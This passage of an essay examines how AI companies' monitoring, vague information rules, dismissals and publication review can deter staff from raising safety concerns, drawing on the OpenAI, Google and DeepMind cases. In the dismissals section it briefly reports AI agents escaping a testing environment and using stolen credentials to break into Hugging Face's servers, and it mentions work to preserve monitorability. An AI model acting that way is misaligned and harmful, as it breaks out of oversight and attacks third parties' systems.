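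### Lawful conversations that look like leaks

Suppose the engineer hasn't contacted a reporter and wants to act entirely within the law. They ask a colleague whether the chatbot has given other dangerous answers, consult a lawyer and then send the test results to the medicines regulator. In the firm's records, this could appear as a sudden interest in another team's files, an email to an outside address and a large download, just as a leak to a rival might.

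Using work systems to contact a lawyer is riskier than many employees realise. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from a work account on a work computer after the company warned that it might inspect them. New Jersey's highest court had protected similar emails in *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), where the employee used a personal account on a company laptop. An engineer who does not yet have a lawyer is unlikely to know this distinction, and may need to use a personal phone to keep the search for one private.

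American labour law gives some protection to conversations between colleagues. An employer may be breaking the law if it spies on workers who are organising over their working conditions, or even if it gives them the impression that it is spying. As with severance agreements, the protection doesn't cover supervisors, and it may not cover conversations about danger to the public.

The engineer can't see what the security team searches for or how it treats an innocent explanation, and may keep quiet to avoid being investigated, even if the firm doesn't want to discourage any of these conversations.

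### The security case

The argument for monitoring is also strong, and some dissenting employees have made it. According to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI staff had raised concerns about lax security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

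One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. The company says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

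The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer accused of bugging a conference room, shows why a firm wants records of employees' searches. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. AI also helped to catch him, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. But without such records, a company would have little chance of spotting a real spy, and the damage from stolen model weights could be far worse than a chilling effect.

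A firm can achieve much of this protection without reading employees' conversations. It can restrict access to the weights and limit how much data leaves its network. A large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a limit on large transfers would stop their theft while still allowing an employee to send a one-paragraph warning about lethal doses. Restricting access to documents harms safety more, because fewer people can then notice a hazard, but it also leaves fewer suspects after a leak.

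Data size won't reveal every leak, because a researcher could describe a valuable training method in a paragraph. A firm that discovers such a leak has a good reason to search messages, but it could still require approval from someone outside the managers' chain of command, restrict the search to that secret, and exclude correspondence with lawyers and regulators. A spy might exploit that exclusion by posing as someone's lawyer, so the firm would need an independent person to check doubtful addresses. These safeguards would slow some investigations, but an engineer could ask for legal advice without wondering who else will read the email.

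## Dismissals for breaking information rules

When an investigation finds that an employee broke an information rule, managers can speak to them informally, give them a written warning or dismiss them. Firms tend to write these rules broadly and leave the choice to managers. A typical rule forbids staff to share sensitive information outside approved procedures, but it doesn't define "sensitive", and the procedures may not cover the case at hand.

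### How a vague rule stops permitted messages

Suppose the engineer testing the medical chatbot works with an outside evaluator and wants to send it 100 messages over a year. Managers would object to 10 of them. If the rule were clear, the engineer would send the other 90. Under a vague rule, the engineer is sure that 30 are safe, but thinks each of the rest carries at least a 1% chance that a manager will later object and dismiss the engineer. If losing the job would cost a year's pay, or about 250 working days, each doubtful message has an expected cost of at least two and a half days' pay. Few people would risk that much to send a helpful email, so the engineer sends only the 30 safe messages and withholds 60 others that managers would have allowed.

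The rule then looks like a complete success, because the security team's records show no breaches. The records leave out the 60 harmless messages that the engineer withheld, some of which might have helped the evaluator find a hazard.

The US Supreme Court recognised this effect in *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), a challenge to loyalty oaths that Washington State required of university staff and other public employees. The Court reasoned that the oaths were so vague that conscientious people could protect their jobs only by keeping to what was "unquestionably safe". The case rested on constitutional rights that bind governments, not private companies, but an engineer at an AI company has the same reason to be cautious.

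Discretion over enforcement makes this worse. If a strict reading of the rule forbids something most staff do every week, such as texting a friend at another lab about work, managers will ignore it nearly every time. They can then find a real breach by almost anyone they want to dismiss. Staff who notice this may conclude that keeping their jobs depends more on staying in favour than on following the rule.

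Firms have reasons to write broad rules. Nobody can list every secret in advance, and a would-be leaker could use a precise list to find what the firm forgot to include. Broad rules also give managers discretion to forgive honest mistakes. A firm could keep these advantages and still remove much of its employees' fear by appointing someone who can approve messages before they send them, and by promising not to punish anyone for sending an approved message.

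### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI based its dismissal of three safety researchers around October 1, 2026 on a rule of this kind. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let staff from METR, the independent evaluator, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the attack.

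Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during that investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on it, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to preserve *monitorability*, roughly the ability to follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. The term appeared in a petition for such a slowdown, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

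The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said then that the three employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

The reasons that the three say they heard in private were narrower, and each was different:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He got no details and nothing in writing, he said in a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
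- **Balesni** said that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.
- **Wang** said that the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, answering the accusations they knew about. They said they weren't the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and had no reason to be, because the article had undermined their own efforts to limit such designs. They also said Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the two inboxes appeared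 as one. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter's defence of Korbak and Balesni depends more on what the rules were at the time. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni checked in with his managers, discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak almost certainly had to discuss some confidential information as METR's technical contact, so his case presumably depends on what he had permission to discuss, and how.

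OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

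These recommendations included keeping OpenAI's promise to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, and stating clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The second is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its policies were already clear, though a company could perhaps have a clear rule against sharing model designs and a vague one about who may talk to METR. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the rules that the three allegedly broke, probably without revealing technical secrets.

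### The Signal messages

According to later reports, OpenAI dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to Greenblatt. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

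If this account is right, OpenAI had a reasonable suspicion but may not have had much proof. An employee who wanted to leak a model design would prefer messages that delete themselves, but many people who work on sensitive subjects turn on this setting for all their chats. Finding the setting on a phone doesn't necessarily reveal what the messages said, and an innocent employee can't produce the deleted messages to show that they were harmless.

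OpenAI had invited Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer, to examine records of the Hugging Face attack, so contact with someone there was not obviously improper. Still, a firm can let an organisation see certain records under agreed conditions without allowing its own employees to discuss other projects with that organisation on their personal phones. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by critics of OpenAI, some of whom help AI whistleblowers, does not address this distinction. It argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI broke the spirit of its promise without knowing what was in the messages.

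### The letter from Congress

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave him until November 13 to answer their 11 sets of questions, Constantin reported.

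The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a stronger claim than the three make about their own contacts with outsiders. By their own account, Korbak was doing the job OpenAI had given him, and Balesni was negotiating with other companies with senior support. If that is true, they may have been treated unfairly without being whistleblowers.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by the deadline or in the three weeks after it, though it may have replied privately. It had answered an earlier letter, in which Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10 about recent security incidents. Both companies sent some information, but *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) called the replies insufficient. According to the October letter, OpenAI's reply had left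 out warnings that two employees had given executives months before the Hugging Face attack. A letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a committee subpoena, can't compel an answer.

The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until it had independent oversight. If they meant the pause in training and evaluation that began on September 20, it was already over. OpenAI said in November that the pause had ended on October 1.

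### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. On a podcast that June, he said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect its secrets from foreign spies, and had shared it with board members after a major security incident. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board. He says that before his dismissal, interviewers asked about his views on safety and whether his team was loyal to the company.

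He says the leak was a document about safety preparations that he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with much of what he had since said about its security.

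In Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI could point to an information breach, even if only a small one, and a grievance over the memo made the penalty harsher. The written warning would be unusually good evidence, since few firms record that they disciplined someone for going to the board, but it wouldn't prove that the same grievance caused the dismissal.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, officially for reasons unrelated to information rules. She led the team that wrote policies for how people may use OpenAI's products, and she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the advocacy group Demand Progress that relies on Wall Street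 Journal reporting.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI had dismissed her on the ground that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders have even less evidence for judging this case than the October one, because an accusation about how one colleague treated another depends on witnesses and private records. In the October case, they can at least argue about whether the policy on sharing information was clear.

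### Protesters at Google and Microsoft

There is less doubt about what employees did when they protest openly. On April 16, 2024, Google workers held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees the next day, and the total soon reached about 50, according to the group that organised the protest.

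Google said the protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and physically impeded colleagues, and that it had confirmed everyone it dismissed was directly involved. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only stood nearby or talked to the protesters. Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". His statement covered far more than occupying an office, so employees who had never considered a sit-in could reasonably have wondered whether they could still safely post criticism.

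Microsoft fired Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer, in April 2025 after she interrupted a speech at its 50th anniversary event to accuse the company of helping Israel's military. Vaniya Agrawal, a colleague who had already given notice, disrupted another session that day, and Microsoft ended her employment early. In August, the company dismissed two employees who had joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith, and two more over protests on its campus.

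In a written notice to Aboussad, reported by CNBC, Microsoft identified the event, said she had meant to cause as much disruption as possible, and pointed out that she could have taken her concerns to her manager or to employee relations. The penalty may have been too harsh, but she and her colleagues knew what it was for. A rule against shouting during a speech is also fairly narrow, so an engineer can obey it and still write to the board.

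In September 2025, after dismissing employees over the occupation of an office, Microsoft conceded part of the protesters' case by cutting off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. This doesn't show that the dismissals were retaliation for dissent, because Microsoft could object to the occupation whatever it thought of the protesters' cause.

### How to judge a claim of retaliation

An employee can break a rule and the firm can still be retaliating when it dismisses them, though arguments about these cases often assume that only one is true. For example, an employee may have sent a confidential document to a friend, and a manager who would have forgiven this in anyone else may have used it to get rid of a critic. The important question is whether the firm would have dismissed the same person for the same breach if they had never raised a concern.

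California law applies a similar test. Under section 1102.6 of its Labor Code, a worker who claims retaliation for whistleblowing has to show that the whistleblowing was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if other factors were legitimate. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. The California Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said that PPG had punished him for reporting that his supervisor told him to mistint slow-selling paint so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back. PPG said that he had missed his sales targets, but under the test Lawson could win even if that was true.

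Four kinds of evidence help to show what a firm would have done.

| Evidence | Suggests that the breach was the real cause | Suggests retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The investigation began before the employee raised a concern | It began just after the concern, with no new breach to prompt it |
| Similar breaches | Uncritical colleagues lost their jobs for the same thing | Uncritical colleagues got a warning or nothing |
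| Written reasons | Managers recorded the rule, the act and the date before the dismissal | Managers gave reasons only aloud, or wrote them down once a dispute began |
| Consistency | The employee, other staff and the press hear the same reason | The reason changes when someone challenges it |

Timing is the easiest of these to establish and probably the least reliable, at least for safety staff. A researcher who raises a concern every month will have raised one in the month before any dismissal, whatever the reason for it. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court also held that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer goes ahead with a plan it was already considering before a complaint.

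The timing in the October case fits both accounts. The Information published its article on September 1, so an investigation into the leak could well have led to dismissals a month later. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out in late August, so a company angry about its findings could also have acted by then. Koch stresses that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside evaluator. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but a company that wanted to punish people for talking to evaluators would have had good reason to avoid that week.

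How the firm treats similar breaches is much better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers. Ten of them had criticised the company, which fired three people, all critics. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about 1.2% (120 of the 9,880 possible groups of three). This would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the critics might have shared more sensitive material. An investigator would want to compare employees who had shared similar material.

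OpenAI has published nothing that would allow this comparison. The House Democrats asked whether it had fired others for raising safety concerns, but it would be at least as useful to know how many employees had similar chats and kept their jobs. In July, hundreds of OpenAI staff publicly supported a slowdown, and the company isn't known to have fired people for signing. This is a small point in its favour, since open disagreement with its strategy was apparently not enough to get someone fired.

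The lack of written reasons is the hardest part of OpenAI's conduct to defend. The company has understandable grounds for not telling the public what the three shared, but those grounds don't explain why it would give Korbak no details of what he had said or when, since he already knew what he had told METR. A lawyer might advise saying as little as possible in case he sued. American employers also generally don't have to explain a dismissal, so the lack of a written reason is weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be in a country where employers must give one.

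The evidence on whether OpenAI has been consistent is mixed. Its public explanation has hardly changed since October 1, but "mishandled sensitive information" is broad enough that it could cover Korbak's conversations with METR, Wang's mistaken click and the Signal chats. When Forlini asked, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and didn't link the dismissals to METR. That pattern could include METR, so this doesn't quite contradict what Korbak says the company told him. But if he reports the meeting accurately, he heard only part of the case against him. The three also say that colleagues had heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, an allegation that nobody had put to them. If OpenAI relied on that allegation, it never gave them a chance to answer it, but the rumour may only be staff guessing at the reasons for the dismissals.

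The public evidence is therefore consistent with serious breaches that would have led to anyone's dismissal, and with minor ones that OpenAI punished because it was tired of its safety staff talking so much to outsiders. It gives stronger grounds for criticizing how OpenAI carried out the dismissals than its reasons for them.

### Why outsiders rarely find out

A firm that explains a dismissal in detail risks a defamation suit and may expose colleagues who gave evidence or reveal the secret it is trying to protect. If its lawyers ran the investigation, legal privilege may cover the findings. A dismissed researcher who published the disputed messages to show that they were harmless could be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and in the October case some of the messages may no longer exist. If the two sides settle or go to private arbitration, the evidence may never become public.

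Third parties often have their own reasons not to comment on a dismissal. METR must know a good deal about how Korbak communicated with it, but it declined to comment to NPR. It may think that a personnel matter is none of its business. It also needs OpenAI's cooperation to examine future incidents, so contradicting OpenAI in public would be risky.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control over incidents with an outside victim. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But in a dismissal, the only victim with separate records is the person dismissed. If an independent reviewer could read the policies and messages and compare OpenAI's penalties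 for similar breaches, they could report whether the dismissals were consistent without publishing any secrets. The three addressed their letter to bodies that might have commissioned such a review.

### What colleagues learn

Colleagues who remain know only slightly more than outsiders. If OpenAI researchers believe the company, they learn that some kind of contact with outside experts is a firing offence, but not which kind. If they believe the three, they learn that it is dangerous to work closely with evaluators when managers might come to distrust them for it. Either way, their safest response is to send METR fewer messages. The letter says that everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is".

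Even a justified dismissal can have a chilling effect. If Korbak had sold a model design to a competitor, OpenAI could have said so, and honest staff would have had nothing to fear. Because OpenAI gave only a general reason, staff have to guess what he did, and cautious people will guess something they do themselves. When they discuss their guesses with each other, as in Morrison and Milliken's model of organisational silence, the fear can spread.

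So far, the main evidence that OpenAI's staff have become afraid comes from the three people it dismissed, who have good reason to believe it. They were in touch with former colleagues, but fear is hard to measure from outside, and some employees may have become angrier and more outspoken instead. Wang urged employees to take a stand, and said that "you could be next, without being told why". Anyone who took that literally might well keep quiet, so the warning could add to the fear.

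OpenAI could test this by asking METR whether OpenAI staff now share less than they did in the summer. OpenAI's own count of suspected breaches would be less useful, because it would fall even if the messages researchers stopped sending were warnings about a model.

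## Company review of research before publication

An employee who wants to warn outsiders without risking dismissal can ask for permission first. Researchers at technology companies usually do this through publication review. These companies employ many of the people who study AI's harms, so their reviews affect what everyone else knows about those harms.

### From draft to publication

Suppose the engineer who found the lethal doses writes a paper on how often medical chatbots give dangerous advice. The engineer submits a draft, usually naming the conference or journal and its deadline. A manager reads it, and someone checks it for trade secrets. If the subject is sensitive, lawyers and policy and communications staff may read it too.

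These reviewers can approve the paper, refuse it, delay it or ask for changes. Some changes correct mistakes, but others alter the message. For example, a reviewer may ask the engineer to remove the product's name or add a paragraph about the company's safeguards, or a lawyer may suggest milder wording for a finding. A delay can have as much effect as a refusal, because many conferences accept papers only once a year and the company may have replaced the chatbot before the next one.

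If an engineer's paper on lethal doses takes eight months to get through review and a colleague's paper on faster training takes a week, the engineer has a good reason to study faster training next. Review delays can therefore discourage research on a subject even though nobody has banned it and there is no rejected draft for a journalist to find.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google reviews every paper its staff want to publish. In June 2020 it added another stage for some papers, asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain topics, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The dozens of topics included the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal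 page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

Reviewers also intervened late in some projects. Shortly before the publication of a paper on recommendation systems, such as the AI that chooses videos on YouTube, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results and offer too little diversity of content. The published version said that they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and no longer mentioned Google products.

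Other changes were smaller. Researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on translation after reviewers asked them to. Other researchers found that AI models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After exchanging more than 100 emails with reviewers, they removed a discussion of the legal risks, and Google let them publish the finding.

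Reuters found three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Google said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three is a small share of that total, but there may have been more cases, because the reporters depended on staff who were willing to show them internal messages.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

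Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, submitted a conference paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft that had 128 references and raised four main concerns: training the models used a lot of energy and money, nobody could properly check such large collections of text for bias, work on the models drew effort away from other kinds of AI, and their fluent text could easily deceive people. Google's search engine already relied on a language model.

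Google told the authors to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, explained why in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints in full. Dean wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but received the draft a day before the deadline, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said a cross-functional team then found that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

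Gebru gave a different account in an email to an internal mailing list for women and their allies. She wrote that she had told the policy and public relations staff about the paper before she began writing, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. She had also sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She was then called to a meeting at a few hours' notice and learned that she had about a week to retract the paper. Her manager could read her the objections from a "privileged and confidential" document, but she could not know who had written them. She sent a detailed reply and got no answer.

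Both accounts of the timing could be true, since the authors could have told reviewers about the project well before giving them a finished draft. Missing the two-week deadline would justify a late review, but it is a weaker reason to demand a retraction, because the conference still had to review the paper and the authors could have added the missing references. The draft that MIT Technology Review read already mentioned some research on efficiency and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's scientific objections may have been sound, but if reviewers raise such objections mainly against papers that criticize the company's technology, those papers face a stricter review than others.

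Gebru told Google that she would leave on an agreed date unless it met several conditions, including naming everyone who had been consulted. Google said that it accepted her resignation, while Gebru says that it fired her. Google ended her employment immediately, reportedly because it thought her email to the mailing list was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. In that email, she had advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". Research on employee silence finds that this sense of futility is a common reason for not speaking up.

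It isn't clear whether her paper went through the new sensitive-topics review, so the dispute is good evidence of how much power Google's reviewers had, but weaker evidence of that policy's effect.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. TBS News' *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reports that the dismissal followed recommendations from investigators and a review committee. Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had caused "a domino effect of trauma" and that Google was punishing the team for it, as quoted in Bloomberg's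 *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*.

News reports at the time said that Mitchell had used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If so, she may have broken a security rule because she was documenting a grievance. Taking colleagues' private data would be a serious breach, but Google did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it would have fired a manager who had not criticized the company for the same thing.

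The conference published the paper in March 2021 despite the attempt to stop it. That attempt damaged Google's standing with other researchers. More than 1,600 Google employees signed a letter condemning "unprecedented research censorship", and some outside academics began refusing to review Google's papers, as VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) describes. In February 2021 Google told staff that it would adjust its research policies, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*.

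### How review biases what readers see

Outside academics had reason to worry about Google papers that had nothing to do with Gebru. If a company holds back some unfavourable findings, readers get a misleading picture even when every published paper is accurate.

Suppose a company's researchers do ten studies of its products, and five of them are unfavourable. The company approves all five favourable studies for publication but only two of the unfavourable ones. Two of the seven studies that readers see are unfavourable, so they might conclude that about 29% of the company's studies find problems, when the true figure is 50%.

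If a study takes six months, a researcher who works on favourable subjects publishes a paper every six months, while one who works on unfavourable subjects publishes one every 15 months, because three in five of those studies are never published. By the second year, researchers have learned which two of every five unfavourable studies would pass review, and they don't start the other three.

| | Favourable studies done | Unfavourable studies done | Blocked | Published |
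|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 favourable, 2 unfavourable |
| Second year | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 favourable, 2 unfavourable |

Readers see the same seven results in both years, but the company knows less about its own products in the second year, because in the first it had the three blocked studies in its files. The share of studies that review blocks falls from 30% to zero, so an executive who measured researchers' freedom by this share would think it had increased.

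A public register of studies would let readers see that the company started ten studies in the first year and published seven. They could then ask about the other three, and in this example they would be right to assume that the results were unfavorable to the company. Medical researchers register clinical trials partly for this reason. But a register wouldn't include the studies that nobody started in the second year.

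### Stricter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for staff to publish. The report relied on seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described more bureaucracy, stricter vetting and an embargo of up to six months on some papers.

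Competition seems to have been the reason for most of this review. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to build the GPT models, which became Google's main competition. One current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the Transformer paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

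Some of the reported decisions protected Google's reputation more than its methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, researchers said, DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind blocked some of the OpenAI work to avoid looking hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. If rival companies all withheld such findings about each other, the public would lose one of its better sources of criticism, because a competitor has both the expertise and the motive to find faults.

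DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said that it still shared a lot of research. One DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and some cited the restrictions as a direct reason for leaving.

In August 2026 Google decided to move a team of about 90 people who work on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move puts staff who look for risks under the part of the company that has to defend it to governments, but it doesn't show that Google has blocked any of their work.

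### Policy and economics at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for human-level AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He also said that some limits are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. His criticism is more credible because he accepted the need for limits and objected only to how far they had gone.

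Brundage was on good terms with OpenAI. Altman commented on a draft of his farewell post, and the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his future research. He hesitated to accept because doing so might compromise his independence, or appear to. In 2023, by contrast, Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner helped oversee Altman, so seniority evidently did not make publishing criticism easy.

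When Brundage left, his economic research staff moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of the economics team had left. One, Tom Cunningham, had left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

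Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent staff a memo soon afterwards. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that he wanted OpenAI to "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". It is reasonable to expect a company that may put people out of work to do more than write papers about it. But governments need to know about likely job losses well before anyone has a solution, and a researcher could easily take the memo to mean that findings without one are unwelcome. Many employees already believe they need a solution before they speak up.

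The evidence against OpenAI is fairly thin. It comes mostly from anonymous sources, and a general reluctance to publish is hard to check without an example of a study the company blocked. But Cunningham and Brundage worked on different subjects and left a year apart, and both complained about limits on publishing. This makes it less likely that their complaints were due to one manager or one bad paper.

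### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies can also review research by people they don't employ. Independent evaluators see confidential material, so a company may want to check their reports before publication. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

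The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that the information a company considers most valuable can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Both companies said that their demands were narrower than this suggests. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Disclosing large cuts is valuable because readers then know that something is missing,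 and companies could easily let their own researchers do the same.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. METR will still depend on Anthropic for access to future models, so it may sometimes be reluctant to criticise the company.

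### Good and bad reasons for review

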